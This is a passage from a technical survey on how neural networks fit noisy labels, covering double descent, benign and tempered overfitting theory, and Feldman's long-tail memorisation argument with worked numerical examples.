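Nakkiran and colleagues trained networks of different sizes on CIFAR-10 with 20% of the labels wrong. As training went on, the test error of small networks only fell. In medium-sized networks, which could barely fit the training set, it fell and then rose, so early stopping helped. In large networks, it fell, rose and fell again.

Kubo, Uda and Iida (2026), in *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data*, tracked the third pattern for much longer. They gave 30% of the CIFAR-10 training images wrong labels and trained plain networks with three, five and seven layers. For the first 100 epochs, the seven-layer network learned only the correctly labelled images. It then began to fit the wrong labels, and its test loss rose until about epoch 7,000. The test loss then fell, even though the network had already fitted most of the wrong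 labels and continued to fit them slightly better.

The test loss of the smaller networks did not fall a second time within a million epochs. It rose and stayed high in the three-layer network and never rose in the five-layer network. All three networks ended up fitting correct and wrong labels about equally well, so fitting the noise completely is not enough to bring the test loss back down.

Kubo and colleagues looked inside the networks for an explanation. In the later layers of the two deeper networks, the average response to correctly labelled images of a class, for example frogs, increasingly diverged from the response to mislabelled ones. In an early layer of the seven-layer network, one neuron also became far more active than the rest at about the time the test loss began to fall. The researchers suggest that this neuron helps to compress the general patterns into a small part of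 the network, leaving the rest free to store wrong labels. The evidence for this is thin, because the five-layer network separated the two groups about as well without a second descent, and very active neurons eventually appeared in all three networks. The researchers also used test loss to date the phases, and test loss can rise and fall for reasons other than a change in the number of mistakes.

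Test error can also rise and fall during training, and the cause need not be the same as when it rises and falls with model size. Earlier analyses of linear models, which Kubo and colleagues cite, attribute the pattern during training to features that the model learns at different speeds. The early-stopping formula can produce this pattern even when no eigenvalue approaches zero at a threshold. Suppose there are two signals of size 1, one in directions with eigenvalue 1 and the other in directions with eigenvalue 0.001, and noise of 0.5 in a large group of directions with eigenvalue 0.1. The squared distance from the true labels starts at 2 and falls to 1.07 by t = 5, as the model learns the fast signal. It rises to 1.40 by t = 50, as the model fits the noise, and then falls to 0.50 by t = 5,000, as the model learns the slow signal.

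### Does the peak matter in practice?

Much of the evidence for a large peak comes from datasets with added noise. OpenAI's *Deep double descent*, a summary of the work by Nakkiran and colleagues, calls the peak without added noise "smaller and easy to miss". In *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations* (2025), Umar, Nando Tezoh and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer on 4,000 MNIST digits, as Belkin and colleagues had done. The peak grew with the share of wrong labels and was very small when they added none. They suggest that the remaining peak comes from mistakes in MNIST's own labels. *Class-wise Activation Unravelling the Engima of Deep Double Descent* (2024) concludes that a peak at the threshold is not universal in deep learning. But real labels often contain mistakes, and the CIFAR-100 and translation results show that a peak can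 appear without added noise.

Suitable regularisation removes the peak, which is a stronger reason to doubt its practical importance. Hastie and colleagues proved that, for isotropic inputs, least squares with the best amount of weight decay beats the unpenalised fit at every ratio of features to examples. If r² = 5σ² and n = p = 100, the excess risk with weight decay is about 1.8σ², whereas the unpenalised formula gives infinity. Weight decay also makes extra data useful again. With 100 features, going from 50 to 90 examples cuts the excess risk from 3.1σ² to 2.0σ², whereas without weight decay the risk rises from 3.5σ² to 9.5σ².

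Hastie and colleagues showed that leave-one-out cross-validation, which holds out each training example in turn, finds the best amount of weight decay in the limit of large n and p. This is convenient when there are too few examples to set some aside for validation.

Early stopping works similarly, because gradient descent fits the directions with tiny eigenvalues last. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) suggests that such measures may explain why studies of how language models improve with size generally do not find double descent. But these measures have to be strong enough to work. Nakkiran and colleagues still found peaks when they trained on altered copies of the images.

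*Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* also repeats an objection from Curth and colleagues, that the number of parameters may be a poor measure of a model's complexity. If so, the horizontal axis of an error curve can mix two kinds of complexity. The clearest example is an experiment by Belkin and colleagues on random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. They first grew each tree until it could fit the training set, then added more trees. Larger trees can fit more noise, whereas averaging more trees reduces variance, as in any ensemble. As expected, the error curve turns where the experimenters switched from growing trees to adding them.

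The same switch occurs in least squares, though less obviously. Below the threshold, an extra feature lets the predictor fit more of the training labels. Once the predictor fits them all, an extra feature only allows smaller weights. The objection therefore weakens the claim that greater complexity first hurts and then helps. But a developer choosing a width still faces the peak, and the objection does not apply to experiments that keep the model fixed and vary the data or the training time.

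### Did older theory already explain it?

Wilson (2025) argues in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* that double descent is neither new nor specific to deep learning. Physicists described it about three decades before it became well known, and it occurs in linear models as well as in a ResNet-18. Wilson's explanation is that larger models past the peak fit the training data about equally well but can be more compressible, meaning that a shorter description can specify the trained model.

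Older theory can turn a short description into a guarantee. If C bits are enough to specify a trained classifier, in a code fixed before anyone sees the data, then with probability at least 1 − δ

expected error ≤ training error + √((C ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/(2n)).

For a network that fits all 50,000 training labels, with δ = 0.05, the bound on error is 26% if the network takes 10,000 bits to describe and 8.3% if it takes only 1,000, even if the network with the shorter description has many more weights. Unlike the Rademacher bound, this one depends on the particular network that training produced, so it can be lower for a network that learned a rule than for one that memorised random labels.

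This answers the claim that double descent contradicts statistical theory, but it does not explain why training finds more compressible solutions in larger networks. OpenAI said in its summary that it did not yet understand why gradient descent tends to find good solutions, and there is still no complete theory. The bound is also of little use on small datasets. With 200 examples, the network that needs 1,000 bits has a bound of 132%, which guarantees nothing.

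## When does fitted noise harm predictions?

Fitted noise does harm when it changes a model's predictions for inputs other than those with noisy labels. In linear regression with many more weak features than examples, a model can fit noisy labels exactly and still predict almost as well as possible. Deep networks trained to an exact fit usually do worse, but much better than guessing. In experiments, their error rises roughly in line with the share of wrong labels, and more data of the same quality does not remove that error.

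### Benign, tempered and catastrophic overfitting

In *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022) classify learning methods by the value their expected error approaches as the number of training examples grows without limit.

| Class | Squared error | Error rate with K equally common labels |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | The Bayes risk | The Bayes risk |
| Tempered | Above the Bayes risk, but finite | Between the Bayes risk and guessing |
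| Catastrophic | Infinite | The same as guessing, 1 − 1/K |

According to *What Interpolators Store and What They Express*, an exact fit stores the same noise in all three cases, but the cases differ in how much that noise affects predictions on new data.

The nearest-neighbour rule, which copies the label of the closest training example, is tempered. Suppose there are two classes and noise flips 20% of labels at random, in both training and new data. In a large training set, the closest example almost always has the same true label as the new input. The copied label and the new example's own label are each wrong with probability 0.2, independently of each other. They differ when exactly one of them is wrong, which has probability 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. The best possible error rate is 20%, so the excess risk stays at about 12 percentage points even as the training set grows. Measured against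 the true labels, the rule is wrong about 20% of the time.

With 20% label noise, a majority vote among the three nearest examples gets the true label wrong with probability 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104, which gives about 26% error measured against noisy labels. Any fixed number of neighbours leaves some excess risk. If the number grows logarithmically with the size of the training set, the vote becomes benign, although it no longer fits every training label. The classification covers such methods too. It also counts a model that is too simple to learn the true rule as tempered, so a tempered result does not by itself show that noise caused the error.

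### How weak features absorb noise

In *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019) worked out when fitting a linear model exactly to its training data does little harm to its predictions. They studied the exact fit with the smallest sum of squared weights, which gradient descent usually finds.

Suppose there are 100 examples with five strong features, each with variance 1, that determine the true labels, and 10,000 weak, irrelevant features, each with variance 0.001. All the features are independent with mean zero. The dot product of one example's weak features with themselves is about 10,000 × 0.001 = 10, while the dot product of two different examples' weak features is typically only √10,000 × 0.001 = 0.1 in size. The weak features therefore work almost like an identifying code for each example, and the predictor uses them to fit whatever the strong features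 don't, including the noise.

A new input's weak features match each of these codes by only about 0.1/10 = 1%, with a random sign. If the noise has variance σ², the 100 fitted noise values together add an error of typical size √100 × 0.01σ = 0.1σ to the new prediction, or a variance of 0.01σ². Estimating the five strong weights from 100 noisy labels adds at most about (5/100)σ² = 0.05σ² more. The weak features also fit a little of the signal, which shrinks the strong weights by about 9%, as weight decay would. This shrinkage loses less than 1% of the signal's variance.

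The last section's model with 1,000 equally strong features also had low variance, but it missed most of the signal. A model can therefore fit noise without harming its predictions only if the extra features are weak as well as numerous.

Bartlett and colleagues extended this to features of any strength. Let λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … be the variances of the inputs along their main directions. Two "effective ranks" describe the directions left after the first k:

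r_k = (λ_{k+1} + λ_{k+2} + …) / λ_{k+1}

R_k = (λ_{k+1} + λ_{k+2} + …)² / (λ_{k+1}² + λ_{k+2}² + …)

If the m remaining directions all have the same variance, both ranks equal m. Unequal variances lower them. For example, if the remaining variances are 4, 2, 1 and 1, then r_k = 8/4 = 2 and R_k = 64/22 ≈ 2.9.

The first rank determines where the strong directions end. Let k* be the smallest k for which r_k is at least a certain constant times n, the number of examples. If k* is small compared with n, the noise adds an excess risk of

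σ²(k*/n + n/R_{k*}),

up to constant factors. In the example k* is 5 and R_{k*} is 10,000, which gives the same 0.05σ² + 0.01σ² as before. If k* is not small compared with n, the excess risk is at least a fixed fraction of σ². To preserve the signal, r₀ must also be small compared with n, and in the example it is 15. Bartlett and colleagues proved a lower bound as well as an upper one, so noise can't be harmless unless there are many more weak directions than examples. They left the constants unspecified, however, so the formula shows how the risk scales but does not predict it for a particular dataset.

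### What the benign results assume

The most important assumption is that the number of input dimensions is high compared with the number of examples and grows faster. If the source of the data stays fixed while the dataset grows, the fit is benign only under very narrow conditions. Bartlett and colleagues found that, for variances of the form 1/(k^α ln^β(k+1)), α must be exactly 1 and β must be above 1, so even variances that fall as 1/k^1.1 fall too fast. Real datasets usually come from a fixed source. For example, the number of pixels in each photograph usually stays the same as an image dataset grows.

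The proof also assumes that the inputs are combinations of independent components. The features in the linearised model of a very wide network do not meet this condition, and Bartlett and colleagues say their theorem does not apply directly to deep networks.

The training method matters too. Optimisers such as Adam and Muon, often used instead of plain gradient descent, can favour fits whose weights are small by a different measure. Barzilai and Shamir (2026), in *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions*, proved that exact fits can still be benign under several such measures, but the weak features may have to be much weaker. Adam, for instance, sometimes finds the fit whose largest weight is as small as possible. With n examples and N weak features of variance v, the guarantee for gradient descent requires Nv to be much smaller than n, while the guarantee for this fit requires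 N²v to be much smaller than n. With 100 examples and 10,000 weak features, v would have to be well below 0.000001 instead of 0.01.

Barzilai and Shamir also found a case where fitted noise does serious harm. If each feature takes only two values, the fit with the smallest sum of absolute weights can have an excess risk of at least σ² ln(n)/9, with probability at least one in five. This bound grows without limit as the number of examples n increases. Gaussian features with the same variances would make the same kind of fit benign, so it is risky to rely on variances alone. The two-valued features let the predictor fit noise in a way that makes the weight on the strong feature depend on the largest errors instead of the average ones. The construction needs more than 2n × 2ⁿ features, which is 42 million for 20 examples, so it does not describe ordinary data.

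When the dimension is fixed, fitted noise can harm predictions even if the fitted function is smooth. Karhadkar, Sietsema and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces*, studied functions that fit noisy labels exactly and are nearly as smooth as an exact fit allows. For a range of smoothness measures, they proved that excess risk stays above a positive constant however many examples there are. A smooth function that fits a wrong label must also be wrong in a small region around that example. Doubling the number of examples roughly halves the volume of each region but doubles the number of regions, so they still cover about the same share of the input space. The lower bound weakens for rougher functions, which can fit a wrong label with a narrower spike.

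Karhadkar and colleagues also summarise a result by Kornowski and colleagues (2023) on networks with one hidden layer. The true label was always the same, and noise flipped some of the n training labels. Overfitting was benign if the input dimension was at least about n² log n, but tempered if the inputs were one-dimensional. For 100 examples, that threshold is about 46,000 dimensions, ignoring constants.

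### How much harm to expect in a fixed dimension

Mallinar and colleagues estimated how much fitted noise harms predictions in kernel regression. This method predicts from a fixed measure of similarity between inputs, and it is equivalent to linear regression on a fixed, often infinite, set of features. The linearised model of a very wide network is an example of kernel regression.

Their starting point is an approximate formula from earlier work. Each direction i has a "learnability" between 0 and 1,

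Lᵢ = λᵢ/(λᵢ + κ),

where λᵢ is its eigenvalue. For an exact fit, κ takes the value that makes the learnabilities add up to n. As the data grow, the expected squared error on new noisy labels approaches

σ² × n/(n − ΣLᵢ²).

With 100 examples, the learnabilities might be 1 in 100 directions and 0 in all the others. The denominator is then zero and the error is infinite, as it is at the interpolation threshold. If the learnabilities are instead 0.01 in each of 10,000 directions, ΣLᵢ² is 1 and the error is 1.01σ², barely above the Bayes risk of σ². As in linear regression, noise does little harm when it is spread over many directions.

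The speed at which the eigenvalues fall determines the class:

- **Benign:** the eigenvalues fall only just faster than 1/i, for example as 1/(i log² i).
- **Tempered:** they fall as 1/i^α with α above 1. ΣLᵢ² then approaches (1 − 1/α)n, so the error approaches ασ² and the excess risk (α − 1)σ².
- **Catastrophic:** they fall at least as fast as 1/i^(log i).

A fixed amount of weight decay makes any of these benign, because the model no longer fits the noise exactly.

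For data that fill d dimensions, the exponent α is 1 + 1/d for standard very wide networks and for the Laplace kernel, whose similarity falls exponentially with distance. The predicted excess risk is therefore σ²/d, or 0.1σ² in ten dimensions. The Gaussian kernel, whose eigenvalues fall much faster, overfits catastrophically.

The formula is not rigorous, because it treats the features as if they were random Gaussian numbers. When Mallinar and colleagues simulated Gaussian features, the errors at about 1,000 examples were close to ασ². The formula is less accurate in one dimension, where a Laplace kernel with plenty of data nearly joins neighbouring points with straight lines. At a fraction u of the way between two points, the variance of the prediction is ((1 − u)² + u²)σ², which averages 2σ²/3 over the gap, whereas the formula gives σ². The formula therefore puts the method in the right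 class but overstates the harm by 50%.

### Noise profiles of deep networks

Mallinar and colleagues tested deep networks using noise profiles, which plot the error a method approaches as its training data grows without limit against the amount of noise added to the training labels. They estimated this error by training on larger and larger datasets and testing on clean labels. With two classes, a benign method's profile stays flat until half the labels are wrong, while a tempered method's profile rises.

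A Wide ResNet, a convolutional network with many channels per layer, was trained to distinguish animals from vehicles in CIFAR-10 photographs. It fitted all its training labels, including those that had been flipped to the wrong class. Test error rose with the share of flipped labels and levelled off well above zero as the dataset grew, a pattern called tempered overfitting. The same happened with all ten classes. Even when the correct label was the same for every input, a three-layer network trained to fit slightly noisy data exactly did not fully learn this.

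In the classification experiments, the profiles approached straight lines with a slope of about one, so flipping another 1% of the training labels added about one percentage point of error on clean test labels, as it would for the nearest-neighbour rule. Mallinar and colleagues say that nobody has explained this slope. In kernel regression, the excess risk is also proportional to the noise, but the constant of proportionality is usually less than one.

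Wide ResNets trained to tell zeros from ones in photographs of house numbers did much better when training was stopped early. Their test error then approached zero as the dataset grew, even when a sizeable share of the training labels was wrong. When they were trained to an exact fit, the profile was again close to a straight line. A plain network trained on a two-class version of MNIST was also close to benign after one epoch and tempered after an exact fit.

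In another experiment, every label was 1 plus random noise with variance 1, so the best prediction was always 1. Test error fell almost to the Bayes risk early in training. Once training error dropped below the Bayes risk, which is possible on a large dataset only by fitting noise, test error rose until it levelled off.

These results come from moderately sized datasets with artificial noise, and the limits are extrapolated. Mallinar and colleagues leave open whether fitting deep networks exactly might be benign or catastrophic on other tasks.

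### Proofs for deep networks

*Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets* (Harel, Hoza and colleagues, 2024) proves that overfitting is tempered for two kinds of deep network, the one with the fewest weights that fits the training set exactly and one drawn at random from all those that fit it exactly. If a small network gives the true labels and noise flips each one independently with probability ε, the error on new noisy labels approaches 2ε(1 − ε) in both cases. For ε = 0.2 this is 32%, as for the nearest-neighbour rule. If the noise can depend on the input, the proof gives only an upper limit, which is about 39% for ε = 0.2.

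The proof builds a network from one part that calculates the true labels and another that stores which training labels are wrong. The second part uses only about as many weights as it needs to store that information, so the smallest network that fits the training labels cannot be much more complicated than this one. A randomly chosen network that fits them also tends to be simple, because a large network can contain a small one in a huge number of ways, with the unneeded units switched off and most of their weights free to take any value.

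The theorem covers networks with binary weights, binary inputs and at least 16 layers. The number of examples, n, must be much larger than the square of the input dimension but much smaller than the square root of the number of possible inputs. For random fits, each layer must also be wider than n^(3/4). With 1,000 examples, that means at least 178 units per layer and well over 2,000 in total. The error term is small only when there are far fewer units than examples, so the theorem guarantees nothing for a dataset of this size.

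Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, extended the argument for random fits to networks with ordinary continuous weights. If a share ε of the labels is wrong, their bound on the share of new inputs with a wrong output is roughly Wε, where W is the network's width. With a width of 100, the bound is informative only if fewer than 1% of labels are wrong. It also holds only for particular sizes of training set and eventually grows with the logarithm of that size, so it does not prove a tempered limit. Madhow and Wang acknowledge that no real training method draws its weights at random from all exact fits. They wanted to find out how much of a network's success comes from the architecture alone.

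### What the limits mean for one small dataset

*Benign Overfitting under Heterogeneous Input Fusion* (2026) defines benign overfitting as a property of a sequence of learning problems, in which the dimension and the noise may change as the number of examples, n, grows. A single trained network therefore can't be classed as benign, tempered or catastrophic, because the class depends on what would happen with larger datasets that nobody has collected. For example, one rule might always take a vote among the three nearest neighbours, while another sets the number of neighbours to the natural logarithm of n, rounded to a whole number. With 20 examples, both rules use three neighbours and make identical predictions, but the first is tempered and the second is benign.

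A benign method can also do badly on a small dataset. Suppose a linear problem with n training examples has 20 strong directions and n² equally weak ones whose total variance is small. The excess risk due to noise is then about σ²(20/n + 1/n), which approaches zero as n grows but is 0.42σ² with 50 examples. By the kernel formula, a Laplace kernel in 20 dimensions is tempered, but its excess risk approaches only 0.05σ² as n grows.

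Conversely, a catastrophic method may look safe when the training set is small. In the Gaussian kernel experiments, error began to grow only after the training set passed a certain size, which was larger for inputs with more dimensions.

The limits also leave out the signal a model has not yet learned, which often matters most on a small dataset. In the full kernel formula, the factor n/(n − ΣLᵢ²) multiplies this missing signal as well as the noise. If the missing signal has variance 3σ² and the factor is 1.5, the expected error is 1.5 × (3σ² + σ²) = 6σ², of which 5σ² is excess risk. Removing all the label noise would reduce the excess risk by only a tenth, to 4.5σ². Adding examples would help far more, even if their labels were just as noisy. On a very large dataset, the missing signal is close to zero and the remaining excess risk of a tempered method comes mainly from noise, so correcting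 labels or stopping earlier becomes the better remedy.

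## Can memorising rare examples improve accuracy?

Many rare kinds of input appear in a small training set only once or not at all, which accounts for part of the signal that a model misses. Feldman (2019) argued in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that a model has to memorise the labels of one-off examples to predict new data as well as possible, and that it cannot avoid memorising some useless or wrong labels too. Experiments on images confirm that memorising some examples improves accuracy. The benefit depends on how common the rare inputs are, and part of the measured benefit comes from near-duplicate photographs.

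### The long-tail argument

A class such as "bird" contains many subgroups, like different species seen from different angles. A few subgroups are common and most are rare, but together the rare ones can make up a large share of the data. Statisticians call this a long tail.

Suppose a model can't predict a subgroup's label until it has trained on at least one example from that subgroup. In a training set of n examples, many subgroups will appear exactly once. If such a subgroup makes up about 1/n of all data, memorising its one example improves predictions on about 1/n of new inputs. If the subgroup is far rarer, memorising its example barely improves accuracy. Both kinds of subgroup appear once in the training set, so the model can't distinguish them and has to memorise all of these examples to get the benefit of the useful ones.

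One of Feldman's examples, with numbers filled in, shows how large the effect can be. The training set has 1,000 examples, and a coin flip gives each subgroup one of two labels. Half of all data comes from 500 subgroups, each with a frequency of one in a thousand. The other half comes from 500,000 subgroups, each with a frequency of one in a million. About 184 of the more common subgroups and about 500 of the very rare ones will appear exactly once in the training set.

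A model that memorises every label and guesses elsewhere has an error rate of 34.2% on new data. If it also guesses on the 684 one-off examples and their subgroups, its error rises to 43.4%. Nearly all of this increase comes from the 184 useful examples, because memorising the other 500 lowers the error by only 0.025 percentage points in total.

Memorising one-off examples still improves accuracy if some labels are wrong. With 10% of labels wrong, a memorised one-off label is right 90% of the time and a guess only 50%, so memorising these labels lowers the error by 7.4 points instead of the 9.2 points it would with no wrong labels. But when a wrong label belongs to a subgroup with many correctly labelled examples, the network can learn the right answer from those examples, and memorising the wrong label can only increase the error.

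Feldman proved that the expected error of any learning method is at least

lowest achievable error + τ × (expected number of one-off examples it gets wrong),

when the labels are correct. Here τ is the average frequency of a subgroup, given that it appeared exactly once:

τ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹],

where α is the frequency of a randomly chosen subgroup. In the example τ is about 0.00027. Guessing gets 342 of the 684 one-off examples wrong, and 342 × 0.00027 gives the same 9.2 points.

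The usual advice to balance training error against complexity fails here. Memorising one more label lowers the training error by 1/(2n) on average but raises the Rademacher complexity by about 1/n, so minimising their sum would leave every one-off example unfitted.

### How much depends on the frequencies

The argument holds only if a good share of the data comes from subgroups with frequencies near 1/n. If 25 subgroups with a frequency of 2% each replace the 500 more common ones, each will appear about 20 times in training. The roughly 500 remaining one-off examples will all come from the very rare subgroups, and memorising them gains only the 0.025 points. Feldman proved more generally that a model loses almost no accuracy by not memorising when no subgroup has a frequency within a wide enough range around 1/n.

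Feldman's main numerical case uses a Zipf distribution, in which the i-th most common subgroup has a frequency proportional to 1/i. With 50,000 subgroups, 50,000 examples and ten classes, about 17% of the examples are the only ones from their subgroup. A model that fails to fit them loses about 7 percentage points of accuracy, when the lowest achievable error is about 15%. Datasets with detailed annotations show long tails, but the relevant subgroups are the ones the network's features separate, which may not match human categories. Nobody can therefore look up their frequencies in a real dataset and calculate the loss of accuracy.

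### Scoring the memorisation of one example

Feldman defined a memorisation score for each training example:

score = P(correct label when trained with the example) − P(correct label when trained without it).

The probabilities are over the random choices made in training. If networks classify an image correctly 98% of the time when trained on it and 20% of the time when trained without it, the image's score is 0.78. The expected average score over the training set equals the expected generalisation gap, apart from the tiny effect of training on one fewer example.

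This link answers an objection based on a finding by Arpit and colleagues that regularisation can reduce the fitting of random labels with little loss of accuracy on true ones. Feldman points out that nearly all their regularised networks still fitted the true training labels almost perfectly, while test accuracy was at most 78%. The gap between training and test accuracy implies an average memorisation score of about 0.2 or more.

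Feldman also calculated that, with ten classes and 5,000 subgroups following a Zipf distribution, capping every score at 0.5 reduces accuracy by about 1.5 points with 50,000 examples and 3.5 points with 10,000. If one dataset combines two such groups of people, one with 50,000 examples and the other with 10,000, the same limit on memorisation therefore reduces accuracy more than twice as much for the smaller group.

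Measuring the score directly would take millions of training runs for a dataset of 50,000 examples, because each example needs its own set of networks trained without it. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) instead trained thousands of networks, each on a random 70% of the data. For each example, they compared the networks trained on it with the rest, so every network contributed to every score. With 4,000 networks, about 2,800 are trained on a given example and 1,200 are not, which keeps the standard error below 0.02.

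The estimate comes from networks trained on 70% of the data, so it can be too high for near-duplicates. Suppose a network can classify two near-identical photographs only if it has trained on at least one of them. Removing one from the full dataset changes nothing because the other remains, so each has a true score of 0. But when one is left out of a 70% subset, the other is also missing 30% of the time, so each gets an estimated score of 0.3.

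### What Feldman and Zhang found

Feldman and Zhang trained 4,000 networks on MNIST, 4,000 on CIFAR-100 and 2,000 on ImageNet. Images with memorisation scores near 0 were typical of their class, while those with scores near 1 were unusual, ambiguous or mislabelled. About 32% of ImageNet's training images scored at least 0.3. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 points for removing the same number of random images.

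The difference of 0.8 points is modest, though the high-scoring images included mislabelled ones, and removing those may have improved accuracy. The comparison also can't isolate the benefit of memorisation, because removing an image removes everything the network learned from it, including features that the image shares with others.

In their second test, they looked for the pairs that the long-tail argument predicts, in which one training image helps the network classify one similar test image. They measured influence the same way as the score, but on a test image instead of the training image. A pair counted if both images had the same label, the training image scored at least 0.25, and including it in training raised accuracy on the test image by at least 15 percentage points.

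| Dataset | Pairs | Test images affected | Share of test set | Affected by only one training image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 35 | 33 | 0.33% | 31 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,015 | 888 | 8.88% | 774 |
| ImageNet | 1,641 | 1,462 | 2.92% | 1,298 |

Removing the training images in the CIFAR-100 pairs, at most 2% of the training set, lowered test accuracy from 76.06% to 73.52%. Accuracy on the 888 affected test images fell from 72.14% to 45.38%, which accounts for 2.38 of the 2.54 points lost. Most of these training images therefore helped with very few test images, as the argument implies. Removing them would probably lower accuracy less on a new test set, because Feldman and Zhang chose them for their effect on this one.

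Some of the benefit also comes from how people collected the data. Where a training image's influence on a test image exceeded 0.4, the two were almost always near-duplicates or photographs from the same series. Memorising the training image helps only because the other is in the test set, and new photographs from elsewhere would seldom match so closely. But more than 80% of the influences were below 0.4, and most of those pairs were similar images from different sources.

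### How stable are the scores?

The scores are stable when averaged over many networks. Feldman and Zhang repeated the search for CIFAR-100 pairs with two separate sets of 2,000 networks and found 1,095 and 1,062 pairs, about 82% of which appeared in both lists. Other architectures gave similar scores if their accuracy was similar.

Memorisation scores vary much more between individual networks than averages over many networks do. *Unintended memorisation of unique features in neural networks* (2022) used a different memorisation score and followed 100 chosen examples over five training runs. The same example could score positive in one run and negative in another. A stable average therefore describes a training method, and a developer with one trained network can't use it to tell exactly which examples that network has memorised.

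The cutoff for calling an example memorised is also a choice. *What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?* (2025) calls the usual value of 0.25 "rather arbitrary", although its main trends held at 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. Memorisation scores rose with the number of classes, so the share of memorised examples is hard to compare between datasets.

Faster ways of estimating memorisation have not worked well. Feldman and Zhang trained only the last layer on each subset, using features from a network trained on all of CIFAR-100. This was 720 times faster but found only 38 images with scores above 0.25, against 18,099 with full training. They concluded that most memorisation happens before the last layer. But the network that supplied the features had already been trained on every "left-out" image, so this method could hardly have detected memorisation in the earlier layers. *Deep Learning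 on a Data Diet* (2021) found no correlation on CIFAR-100 between memorisation scores and three measures of an example's difficulty or importance that need less computation, including how often a network misclassifies the example during training after having classified it correctly.

### Challenges to the argument

*Scaling Up Influence Functions* (2021) ranked ImageNet's training images by self-influence, an estimate of how much training on an image affects the network's prediction for that same image. Removing the images with the lowest values hurt a ResNet-50's accuracy more than removing the same number with the highest values, so common patterns contributed more to accuracy than memorised exceptions. This result limits the importance of memorisation but doesn't refute Feldman, who claimed only that memorisation adds accuracy beyond what common patterns provide.

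A more basic objection is that real learners may be able to distinguish useful rare examples from wrong labels. In Feldman's model, a learner can use only how often a subgroup appeared and how plausible its label is. *APEX* (2026) cites a 2021 study by D'souza and colleagues, which found that unusual but valid examples and noisy ones behave differently during training. A method that used this difference could memorise more of the valid examples and fewer of the noisy ones. Feldman's proof shows that memorising rare examples is necessary, but whether a learner must also memorise wrong labels depends on how well it can separate the two.

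Becker and colleagues tested Feldman's argument by suppressing memorisation while keeping every example in the training set. They penalised features that make random labels predictable. This improved accuracy on the whole of ImageNet, which seems to contradict Feldman. On smaller parts of ImageNet, networks memorised more, but the penalty no longer helped. On a version with very few photographs in some classes, the penalised network failed to learn classes with fewer than 80 training images. When they added wrong labels to ImageNet, the penalty improved accuracy substantially. Memorisation therefore appeared useful where data were scarce and harmful where labels were wrong, as Feldman's argument implies.

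The gain on ImageNet doesn't show that a network predicts better without memorisation, because the penalty acted on the last layer of features and memorisation increased in some earlier layers. When Becker and colleagues penalised all twelve layers, accuracy did not improve. The penalty may also have blocked ordinary learning, since in a class with only a few photographs, features that identify the class come close to identifying each photograph. On CIFAR-100, the penalty reduced accuracy, but by less after new images replaced the test images that duplicated training images.

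Becker and colleagues also question the memorisation score. On CIFAR-100, it had a correlation of only 0.08 with how well their extra layer predicted an image's random label, although repeated measurements of the layer's performance agreed closely (a correlation of about 0.9). They argue that Feldman's score measures whether the rest of the training set is enough to predict an example's label. A network could therefore memorise two near-identical images without either getting a high score. This is a fair criticism of the score as a measure of everything a network stores, but the long-tail argument depends on whether the other examples are enough, which the score does measure.

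*An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) was the first to test this argument on language tasks, and *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, counts the results as support. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorising rare features can also help models handle new combinations of them. Memorisation may also help without a long tail. *ResMem* (2023) describes a linear regression problem, studied by Cheng and colleagues, in which the best predictions require a training error below the noise level.

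### How the need to memorise falls with more data

Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu (2025), in *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities*, asked how much a model must store about its training examples themselves, not only their labels. They measured this as the number of bits of information the model contains about the training set, minus its information about the source of the data.

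In their main problem, a model receives n examples from a cluster and has to tell new members from background points. Each point has d coordinates, which are only weakly related to the cluster's centre. The model can predict accurately from one example, but only by combining weak evidence from a large number of coordinates. Feldman and colleagues proved that any accurate method must store at least about d/n bits. For 10,000 coordinates, ignoring constants, that is 10,000 bits with one example and 1,000 with ten. Averaging the examples cancels some of their noise, so each coordinate becomes more informative and the model can store fewer of them. For n up to about √d, a simple method that keeps only some coordinates of the average comes close to this minimum.

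The need to memorise can fall much faster in other problems. In one, all members of a cluster share the same values on a small set of coordinates and are random elsewhere. A second example from the cluster differs from the first on about half of the irrelevant coordinates, which rules those out. With n examples, the minimum amount of memorisation falls roughly as d/4ⁿ, so each further example cuts it to about a quarter, until there are about log d examples.

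The earlier paper *When Is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* showed that accurate methods sometimes have to store nearly everything about many training examples, including irrelevant details. Its proof relied on clusters with a single example. Feldman and colleagues showed that memorisation can also be necessary when clusters have several examples. With k equally common clusters and about k log k training examples, hardly any cluster appears only once. For the d/n type of problem, a model that does clearly better than guessing must still store about nd bits in total, up to logarithmic factors. A second or third example of each rare subgroup therefore reduces the need to memorise but does not remove it.

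## How do networks behave on small labelled datasets?

With a few hundred or a few thousand labelled examples, a network trained from scratch can usually fit every label and still predict fairly well, but other methods often predict better. The main problem is usually sampling variance, because the examples are too few to separate real patterns from coincidences. The most effective remedies add knowledge from outside the dataset, through artificial training tables, altered copies of images or pretraining. If a pretrained model already has the ability a task needs, very few examples may be enough to bring it out, sometimes just one.

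### Small tables

In *Modern Neural Networks Generalize on Small Data Sets* (2018), Wyner, Olson and Berk trained the same network architecture on each of 116 tables from the UCI repository, a public collection that covers subjects from agriculture to credit scoring. Half of the tables had at most 601 training examples, and the smallest had ten. The network had ten hidden layers of 100 units, or about 155 weights per training example on average. They trained it for 200 epochs without tuning it for any of the tables, and it usually fitted every training label after a couple of dozen epochs.

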